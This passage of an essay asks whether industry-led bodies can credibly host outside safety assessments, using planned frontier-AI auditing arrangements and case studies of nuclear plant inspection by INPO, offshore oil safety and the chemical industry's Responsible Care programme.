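# Can Industry-Led Bodies Host Credible External Safety Assessments?

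## What makes an outside safety assessment credible

An external assessment is an examination of a company's safety, or of its claims about safety, by people who do not work for that company. Governments order some of these examinations, and industries arrange many others for themselves. American nuclear operators, for example, have their plants inspected by their own institute, US stockbrokers answer to a regulator that their fees support, and clothing brands have paid for programmes to inspect the factories they buy from. An industry-led body is an organisation governed mainly or wholly by the companies whose conduct it concerns. It is also the host body when it sets the terms of an assessment, whether its own staff or an outside assessor does the examining.

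Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a body like this by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would be patterned on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator.

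On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord under which AI developers bring in outside auditors to check their safety controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December. The auditors are therefore due before the control standards, which the companies have scheduled for January. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited assessments, which is a reason to be wary of the proposed remedy, more accreditation, but not of the objection itself.

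Customers, insurers, regulators and the public will soon have reports in front of them, then, and will have to decide how much to believe.

### Standards, tests, audits and accreditation

"Assessment" is a loose word for several kinds of work, and a single body may do some of them and leave the rest alone.

A standard is a written statement of what a company must do or what its product must achieve. By convention, "shall" marks a minimum requirement and "should" marks a suggestion, as the CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* explains (the CSB, or Chemical Safety Board, investigates industrial accidents in the United States). So a company can ignore every "should" in a standard and still truthfully claim to conform.

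A test measures a product against a criterion, such as how often a model's safeguards fail under attack. The result applies only to the version tested.

An audit covers more than tests of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. For example, if a company claims that no model reaches its own staff before a safety review, testing the model could not confirm this. An auditor would need the release records and probably some interviews.

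Accreditation is a judgement of whether an assessor is competent and impartial, or whether an organisation that writes standards follows proper procedures. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

The planned AI body would write standards and certify auditors. Whether it would also test models is undecided, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If a company announces that it meets the body's standards, readers would need to ask whether the claim is based on a test by the company's own engineers or on months of work by an accredited auditor.

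### Why an industry would host assessments, and why outsiders doubt them

There are good reasons for an industry to organize these assessments itself. The people who best understand how a refinery or an AI model fails mostly work in the industry. Much of the relevant information is secret, some of it for good reason, and companies share it more readily under terms they helped write. An industry-led body can also revise a standard faster than a legislature can. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility that frontier AI requires.

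Reputation also gives careful firms a reason to police careless ones, because one company's accident can bring public anger and new laws down on all its competitors. But the same shared reputation gives firms a reason to keep each other's faults quiet, which makes this motive less reassuring.

Outsiders doubt safety assessments partly because the assessed company often pays for the assessment, picks the assessor and can withhold the result. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier AI developers grant non-public access through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Several of these researchers work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to describe the contracts but also have a stake in the growth of outside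 assessment.

An assessor who hopes for another contract can make an assessment unreliable without being dishonest, by deciding close calls in the client's favor.

### Credibility, accuracy and acceptance

A finding is accurate if it is right, credible if outsiders have good reason to believe it, and accepted if people actually believe it.

An assessment's correctness, credibility and acceptance often don't go together. A company's engineers may be right that their model is safe, but outsiders have little reason to take their word for it. A careful and fully independent assessor may be wrong because the tools are poor. This is a current concern in AI, where *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks if the developer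 changes the system. People may also accept an assessment because they recognize the seal on the packaging, even when little evidence supports it.

Outsiders usually cannot check an assessment's accuracy themselves, which is partly why they need an assessor. But they can look at how the assessment was set up and ask whether they would have learned of a bad finding if there had been one.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether companies can talk an assessor out of bad findings. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems have a serious fault, and that an assessor catches 16 of them and never fails a sound system. Clean reports then go to the 80 sound systems and the 4 missed ones, so the chance that a system with a clean report is faulty is 4 in 84, a little under 5%. If the companies talk the assessor out of half of the 16 bad findings, 12 faulty systems get clean reports and the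 chance rises to 12 in 92, or 13%, with no change in the assessor's technical skill. If they talk the assessor out of all 16, every system gets a clean report, the chance is 20%, and the reader learns nothing from the assessment.

### Six questions to ask of any assessment

Asking six questions reveals how much a company could skew an assessment of itself. The questions apply to garment factories as well as AI developers.

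1. Who writes the criteria? A developer that confines the examination to the chatbot it sells can pass while a stronger model, in use among its own staff, goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for this reason. Legislators can make the same mistake. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the case of a 2021 New York City law that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, with a scope apparently too narrow to change much in how employers behave.

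2. Who picks the assessor? A company with a free choice can sound out several firms and hire the gentlest. Or it can hire the firm that helped to design its safety controls, an example Desai uses, and that firm then marks its own work.

3. Who pays? An assessor that earns most of its income from one client will think about next year's contract while writing this year's report. Paying and picking are separable, though. A levy on the whole industry could fund an assessor whom somebody else appoints.

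4. What access does the assessor get? Someone who can only type questions into a public chatbot cannot tell whether the company protects the underlying model from theft. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor leans heavily on what the company provides; at the highest, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. They place the best current practice in AI at the first level, and think the top two are not yet feasible.

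5. Who controls publication? A company might commission three assessments and publish the one that went well. Readers who never hear of the other two cannot allow for them. Some secrecy is defensible: Brundage and colleagues would accept a redacted summary for the public if the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, got the full report. But the summary has to state what the assessor did not examine, or customers may take a narrow finding for a general endorsement.

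6. What follows a bad finding? An assessor reports a serious vulnerability, the developer disputes it, the model goes out on schedule, and that is the end of the matter. Pressure to act could come from the host body, through fines or expulsion, or from customers. It could also come from a government backstop, a public authority that can step in when the industry's own body does not.

Strength in one part of an assessment does not make up for weakness in another. An assessor who is chosen at random and has full access to the company is still little help to the public if the company owns the report.

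### How a standards committee works

A committee usually sets the criteria, and unions, environmental groups and members of the public often ask for seats on it. If groups from outside the industry hold seats, it is a multi-stakeholder committee. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sets the rules for American National Standards and accredits the organisations that develop them. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the ANSI (2025) edition of its Essential Requirements remains in force unchanged. The main principles in the requirements are openness, balance, due process and consensus.

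Openness means that anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. The organisation running the process, which ANSI calls the developer, may not set undue financial barriers or require people to join an association to vote.

Balance concerns interest categories, which are groups of members who share a stake. Developers must consider at least three: producers, users and a general-interest category. Further categories to consider "where appropriate" include labour, consumers and the directly affected public. A member's category normally depends on the business or other interests of their employer or sponsor, and developers may not invent categories to get round the balance rule. For safety standards, the historical criterion is that no category makes up more than one-third of the committee. For other standards, no category may hold a majority.

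The balance requirement is weaker than those fractions suggest. Unless ANSI has approved another formula, a developer with a lopsided committee only has to try to recruit members from the missing categories. A separate rule forbids any single interest from dominating the process, but nobody has to test for dominance until an interested party alleges it in writing. A committee can therefore be open without being balanced. For example, on a refinery committee that the CSB reviewed, one to three union representatives sat with roughly 15 to 20 from industry.

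Due process gives every interested party the right to state a position and its basis, have it considered, and appeal. If a member votes no and explains why, the standards developer must try to resolve the objection and reply in writing with reasons. Unresolved objections go back to the whole committee, whose members may then change their votes. The right to appeal covers only procedure, though a developer may choose to hear appeals on the substance of a standard.

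ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. Standards developers set their own voting rules, subject to ANSI's approval. In ANSI's example, a majority of the committee must return a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve.

From that sample rule one can work out what a place on the committee is worth. A seat gets its holder into the room, and on some bodies, though not on an ANSI committee, it may come without a vote. A vote counts towards the total. A blocking share is enough votes to stop a decision, though not to carry one, and under a two-thirds rule it is anything over one-third of the yes and no votes. For a committee of 30:

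| Members voting yes or no | Approvals needed | Objections that block |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 29 | 20 | 10 |
| 24 | 16 | 9 |
| 16 | 11 | 6 |

Blocking a two-thirds ballot at full turnout takes 11 of the 30 seats, so a union with three seats needs eight allies. A category at the one-third ceiling has 10 seats, one short of blocking on its own, but a single abstention elsewhere lets it block. Attendance therefore matters a good deal, and is harder to keep up for a small charity than for a company with a standards department.

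Blocking also favors those who are content with the status quo, so an industry that would rather have no standard gains from every deadlock. A union that wants a stricter standard gains from blocking only if the companies need the committee's approval badly enough to bargain for it. Even then, ANSI's rules let the developer abandon a draft or withdraw an approved standard without a committee vote.

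ANSI's approval is mainly a check on procedure. Its review board can reject a standard as contrary to the public interest, unfair or unsuitable for national use, but otherwise it looks at whether the developer followed the accredited process, reached consensus and tried to resolve objections. A standard may require testing by an independent third party for reasons of health, safety or the environment, but it may not specify which one. A union or an environmental group with enough votes on the committee to block the criteria may therefore still have no say in who carries out the assessment.

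## Nuclear plant inspections by the industry's own institute, and the oil industry's attempt to copy them

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident asked for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept inspecting them too.

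If any industry can host credible assessments without giving outsiders a vote, the nuclear industry probably can. After a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people in 2010, *Lessons Learned* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) held INPO up as a model for the oil companies. INPO's more recent description of itself, in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), shows that the basic arrangement has changed little.

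Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which now has 22 members. Their chief executives sit on its board with INPO's own. Their dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million, and their staff help write the standards that INPO inspects against. Those standards go beyond the federal rules, which the NRC checks, to cover how well people run a plant.

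### One plant evaluation

When the Deepwater Horizon commission described the process, an evaluation took five to six weeks. A team of about 20 spent the first two weeks preparing by reviewing data the plant had sent. Roughly a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one visit, and none could come from the utility under inspection.

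The team then spent two weeks at the plant, watching people work and control room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its reports are not checklists. After the visit, the inspectors needed a week to write up their findings and perhaps another to go through them with INPO's president.

The utility's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting, including a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The inspectors may also share impressions too subjective for the formal report, such as a sense that managers avoid confronting poor work.

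The other chief executives learn the grade as well. At a conference each November, INPO's president meets them in a private room, without their staff, and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

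A poor grade also costs a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. The utilities have told INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had tried when the commission reported, and the commission thought NEIL's board would soon discuss dropping any that did.

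After an inspection, the plant writes a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO checks whether the fixes happen. INPO gives weaker plants more attention and help, often from people who do the same job well elsewhere. According to INPO's 2026 account, a staff member also monitors data from about six plants between visits, looking for early signs of decline.

Since 2021 INPO has also alternated full reviews, done by 18 to 25 people under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with site visits by a core team of four. It adds people to the core team when a plant's performance is concerning. This saves effort at well-run plants, but it depends on INPO correctly judging which plants those are.

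### Why utilities take the grades seriously

In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees describes an industry mobilising against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities", in a passage that the Deepwater Horizon commission quotes. Before Three Mile Island, each company had kept to itself. Afterwards, they all knew that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against the rest, however good their own records were.

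Fear for a shared reputation is not the whole explanation, because it can also keep companies quiet. The government backstop partly explains the rest. INPO's strongest sanction is to suspend a member, but the NRC can close a plant. If INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO is responsible for making sure the NRC finds out. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore has to consider how the regulator might respond, as well as the insurer.

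INPO also does no legislative or media work to promote nuclear power because, by its own account, this could undermine its objectivity and put its nonprofit status at risk. It gets inspectors who know the job by matching industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do, and by borrowing staff from the industry. It expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

As evidence that INPO has made plants safer, the commission pointed to a large fall in automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, along with better training and radiation protection. INPO reports that workers' accident rates and radiation doses are close to their all-time lows. But the NRC, the insurers and the utilities were also working on safety over the same decades, and there is no comparison group of American plants without INPO. The commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have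 helped", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Peach Bottom: two years of private warnings

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned it jointly with other utilities. By the commission's account, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. Their concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and INPO then criticised the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

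INPO's own chronology, which its president, Zack Pate, set out in a private letter to the company's board in January 1988, is less flattering. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. The December 1984 evaluation did find clear signs of decline, and INPO told the chief executive about them. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown. Peach Bottom ran for well over another year, so nobody applied that rule if it already existed in 1986.

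During that time INPO made extra visits, wrote letters and held private meetings with the executives. The NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for a string of operator errors. In the autumn INPO raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to Philadelphia Electric's restart plan, neither reactor could restart until the company had shown in detail how it would run the plant safely. The immediate cause was reports from six General Electric engineers that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired the engineers to help make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after telling management had achieved nothing. Pate's chronology does not mention sleeping operators before the shutdown order.

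INPO had correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown and had repeatedly told the people responsible, but they were defensive and changed too little. Contractors and the regulator eventually stopped the plant.

INPO made more progress once it stopped dealing only with the executives. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan would not fix the underlying problem, which lay in head office. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5. In December it asked to see the company's interviews about the sleeping. The company refused until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. It then let an INPO manager read a stack of papers seven inches thick, which included allegations that staff had played video games and had rubber band fights in the control room, and that on one occasion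 everyone in it was asleep.

In his January 1988 letter to the board, Pate called all this an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, and Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, records that Austin resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public.

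People in the industry concluded from this that INPO had clout. Most of that clout came from showing its findings to people who could act on them, which INPO had waited three years to do.

### Davis-Besse: a mistake the whole industry shared

In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the job, to hold in the pressurised water. GAO (2004), the investigative arm of Congress, called this the most serious safety issue for American nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

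The cause was a slow leak of cooling water, which in this type of reactor contains boric acid. The water escaped through a crack in a nozzle on the lid, and the acid attacked the steel around it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concluded that the company could have prevented the damage. Videotapes from refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000 show the acid deposits growing and turning the color of rust. In 2000 some of the people doing the inspection were astonished at how much there was. They tried to wash the deposits off but ran out of time, and the plant restarted with acid still on the lid.

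The plant's management also showed warning signs of the kind INPO's evaluations are meant to detect. At least 11 times, the company had put off cutting larger access holes that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Its spending on engineering at the plant fell by almost 60% between 1991 and 2001, after inflation.

If INPO kept to a two-year cycle, it evaluated Davis-Besse about three times while the deposits built up. The task force found that some third-party reviews had noted the plant's long history of leaks without connecting the symptoms. INPO's evaluations did not prevent the failure, and outsiders cannot establish whether INPO missed the problem or saw it and could not get the company to act, because they are not allowed to see the grade it gave the plant. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, lists an INPO representative among those who assessed management decisions for its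 root-cause investigation.

The regulator did no better. NRC staff had started drafting an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the process behind this decision lacked credibility. The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million.

The task force's account suggests that both checks failed because they were not really separate. Engineers at the plant, in the wider industry and at the NRC all tended to assume that acid on a hot reactor lid would dry into harmless crystals. Tests had shown that a leaking nozzle could keep the acid wet, and that wet acid could eat away steel at around four inches a year, but few NRC staff knew of the tests. The NRC had also accepted the industry's view of the danger without checking some of the main assumptions behind it.

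This is a limit of peer inspection. An engineer from another plant is very good at noticing what this plant does worse than usual, but much less likely to notice a mistake that everyone makes. In 2003 INPO responded by starting special visits to look for leaks of this kind, and it later made them part of a wider programme on ageing materials.

### Grades the public never sees

INPO forbids its members to pass its reports outside their own organisations because it believes plant staff speak frankly only if they trust inspectors not to make their comments public. This is plausible, since a manager who expected to read the findings in a newspaper would coach the staff before every visit.

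But secrecy protects INPO as well as the plants. With a list of old grades, researchers could check whether plants with poor grades went on to have more accidents, which would be the most direct test of INPO's judgement. Releasing grades after about ten years would make this possible with little loss of candor. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders have too little information to settle either point.

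INPO's grades occasionally become public. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch in New York State, told its members that INPO had graded their plant, Nine Mile Point, a 2.

The public can see the regulator's results, because the NRC (2025) posts an assessment of every plant on its website. But these assessments do little to distinguish better-run plants from worse ones. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. INPO's grades, at least in 2011, spread the plants out more.

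The public never sees INPO's assessments, but the system can still be credible to the public to some extent, because others have access and a reason to complain if the assessments are poor. NEIL continues to use INPO's grades to set premiums and stands to lose money if they are worthless. NRC staff can watch some evaluations if the utility agrees. These observers are imperfect stand-ins for the public, since NEIL belongs to the utilities and covers plant damage and lost power, not harm to the neighbors.

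INPO does not give the public a credible assessment of any particular plant. Someone who lives near Davis-Besse cannot see INPO's findings about it and has to rely on the NRC.

The NRC's role may soon shrink. A presidential order directs it to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and NRC staff have asked the commissioners to approve changes that would concentrate inspectors' time on what matters most for safety. The NRC and INPO are on cordial terms. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the NRC's chair, David Wright, in a "fireside chat" at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. If the NRC inspects less, INPO's work will matter more, and the public will see a smaller share of the checking.

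### Why the oil commission ruled out the industry's trade association

The Deepwater Horizon commission thought the safety problems extended beyond BP to the wider industry. BP's contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, had made serious mistakes on the same well. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

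The commission wanted an industry safety institute, modelled on INPO, in addition to stronger government regulation, and insisted that one could not replace the other. It cited two voluntary programmes as warnings. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the agency's chairman ended in 2008, calling it a failure. Electric utilities managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, while the government held off regulating it, until a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons.

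The obvious host was the American Petroleum Institute (API), which already wrote most of the industry's safety standards. The commission accepted that API had the expertise, but objected that it was also the industry's chief lobbyist and had regularly fought rules that would make drilling safer and more expensive. For years API led the opposition to a rule requiring every offshore company to have a full safety management system. The government announced such a rule in September 2010, five months after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain had taken the same approach.

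People in the industry told the commission that the quality of the standards had also declined. One described them as the "lowest common denominator", meaning that almost any operator could already meet them. The Interior Department often turned API's standards into federal regulations, so the regulations were weak too. There were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or on the pressure test that shows whether it is sealed, and both mattered in the disaster.

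API has defended itself by saying that it keeps its standards work separate from its lobbying, under procedures that ANSI accredits. This answers only part of the criticism, because ANSI looks mainly at whether a committee followed its procedures, and the commission's complaint was partly about consensus itself. If most companies have to agree to a standard, it will tend to require what most of them already do. API has a stronger argument when it points to its expertise. Even the commission thought that a new institute could start from API's recommended practice on safety management.

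The commission's first condition, then, was that the institute should operate apart from API. It also wanted:

- backing from the chief executives and boards of the member companies;
- inspections by the institute's own staff, with experts on loan from the industry;
- standards that matched the best in the world, binding on contractors as well as operators;
- findings shared across the industry, with audit scores going to each company's board and its insurers.

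Because there were so many offshore sites, inspectors would start with the riskiest wells.

It was less sure that the oil companies could do this. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling operations move around and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies were also afraid of revealing trade secrets to competitors or breaking antitrust law. The industry was more fragmented too, with global companies alongside small independents. Fragmentation may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since Rees found that the nuclear utilities were also fragmented before their accident forced them together.

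Insurance is a bigger difference. Nuclear utilities need insurance from NEIL, which expects them to belong to INPO. Oil companies had no such insurer, and the law capped their liability for most damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. As a substitute, the government, which owns the seabed, could refuse to lease drilling sites to any company that stayed out of the institute.

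### The Center for Offshore Safety

API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, the year of the commission's report, and kept it inside API, so the center failed the commission's first condition from the start. People from the member companies govern the center.

Unlike INPO, the Center does not send out its own inspectors. It accredits audit firms, and each member hires one to check its safety management system. Federal rules now require offshore operators to have audits of this kind and send the results to the regulator, so the government sees more of these audits than it does of INPO's work. The public gets an annual report that combines the members' safety figures.

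| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | INPO, with its members | API's committees and the federal regulator |
| Who picks the assessor? | INPO | The company under audit, from accredited firms |
| Who pays? | All members, through dues | The company under audit |
| What access? | Long site visits, simulator exercises and plant data all year | Records, interviews and a sample of offshore sites |
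| Who controls publication? | INPO and its members; the insurer sees reports, the public does not | The company; the regulator gets the audit, the public gets pooled figures |
| What follows a bad finding? | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, possible suspension; the NRC can close the plant | A plan to correct the fault, with the regulator behind it |

The second and third rows matter most. An INPO inspector who gives a plant a rating of 4 will still have a job next year, because all the utilities pay for INPO together and none of them chose that inspector. An audit firm that is hard on an oil company may lose the client, even if the firm is accredited.

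Neither body gives outsiders a vote. INPO has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry, including scientists, educators and business executives, but it can only advise. Unions have no seat on the board, and INPO writes its standards without regard to labor agreements, leaving each utility to deal with any conflict.

It is hard to say whether a union seat would have helped at Peach Bottom. The operators who slept were employees, the people who reported them were contractors whom the operators resented, and Pate, in his letter, treated the employees' association mainly as a threat to the new plant manager's authority. The case for a union seat is stronger at Davis-Besse. The NRC's task force learned of a concern about how thoroughly the lid had been cleaned in 2000, and the plant's ombudsman had apparently never processed it. A union with direct access to INPO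 might have pursued the concern.

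## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, before and after outside audits

Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's programme for improving safety and cutting pollution. The industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, runs the programme and also lobbies for its members, so the Deepwater Horizon commission's objection to API applies here too. The programme ran for more than 15 years before it added compulsory outside checks, which lets researchers compare members' behaviour before and after the change.

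### What members promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of the public with a favorable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

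Canada's chemical trade association designed Responsible Care. Its American counterpart adopted the programme in October 1988 and made it a condition of membership, according to Phillips, who was running it for the American association in 2006. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop record that the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions by 2000.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to adopt practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

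Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's board, made up of chemical executives, could revoke a company's membership, but when King and Lenox wrote in 2000 it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

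Members had also promised to be open about their policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this by phoning 192 of their plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by people from other chemical companies. More than 60% of members took part, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for violations. In a repeat of the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

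### Did membership reduce pollution?

If members of a programme like this pollute more than non-members, it could be because heavy polluters join to deflect criticism, which economists call adverse selection. The programme itself might then have no effect on pollution.

Members might instead be free riding. A company that joins shares in the industry's better reputation whether or not it does the work, so it may leave the work to others. If free riding is the explanation, companies pollute more after joining than they would have if they had stayed out. To distinguish this from adverse selection, researchers have to estimate how much members would have polluted without joining.

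King and Lenox used the emissions reports that chemical plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference:

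relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Responsible Care showed signs of adverse selection. In 1990 its members' plants were dirtier than other plants of the same size and type. Cover for a poor record was probably not the only attraction, because members also tended to be bigger and better known, and a company like DuPont has a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirty companies also did not rush to join in later years.

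Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. This is a poor result, since dirty plants usually have the easiest improvements still to make. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members sped up their reductions while members kept to their earlier pace.

Lasting differences between the firms could explain part of this gap. When King and Lenox removed those differences by comparing each firm only with its own record, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

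Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant joins too. The pressure in New Jersey does not itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner, so a difference between that plant and similar plants outside the programme is more likely to be due to the programme.

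Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts.

The method assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that it can use in Louisiana, which is doubtful. If Dow does pass on what it learns, the Louisiana plant gets cleaner for reasons that have been credited to the programme, which would tend to make the programme look better than it was. The study also relies on which firms had belonged to the association before 1988. That is easier to criticise, because long-standing members may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution.

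### A better record on accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimate that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%.

One proposed explanation for the contrast is that the two improvements differ in what they cost and earn the company. Accidents cost a company money through liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many of them by paying attention. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, and the company may get little in return if the law does not limit the chemical.

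The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is shaky. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The programme appears to reduce accidents only because the statistical model estimates that members' plants would have had a rate of 4.31 without it, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. The result is significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, so any early gain had either faded or spread to the rest of the industry.

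### What the outside audits added

In 2002 the association's board voted to make outside audits compulsory. Phillips explains that performance had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders, who gave the programme little support, were calling for independent oversight. The law had also caught up with Responsible Care, and the share of the programme's requirements that went beyond government regulation fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

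Members argued fiercely over making outside audits mandatory. They worried about the cost during a downturn and did not want another audit. Some also objected that auditing management systems had not been shown to improve performance. The audits became mandatory from 2005, and companies must renew their certificates every three years.

| | Before the audits | Since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The association | The association |
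| Who picks the assessor? | Companies assess themselves; some volunteer for peer review | The company, from approved audit firms |
| Who pays? | The company | Apparently the company |
| What access? | Whatever the company chooses to examine | Records, interviews and visits to headquarters and some plants |
| Who controls publication? | The company and the association | The company gets the report; the association publishes certification status and performance figures |
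| What follows a bad finding? | Offers of help | Corrections, then the association's own disciplinary process |

ANSI's accreditation board, ANAB, approves and monitors the audit firms, which provides a real outside check on auditors' competence and independence. But according to ANAB's *RCMS Approval Program and Audit Service Providers*, it does this work under an agreement with the council and follows the council's requirements. ANAB can therefore discipline a firm that applies the rules badly, but it has no say over the quality of the rules themselves.

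Audit firms compete for the work. The certifier NSF uses its sales page, *RC14001 and RCMS Certifications*, to invite companies to apply for a first certificate or transfer an existing one, so a company that finds its auditor too strict can look for another. In a later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, researchers tested how much this kind of arrangement distorts findings.

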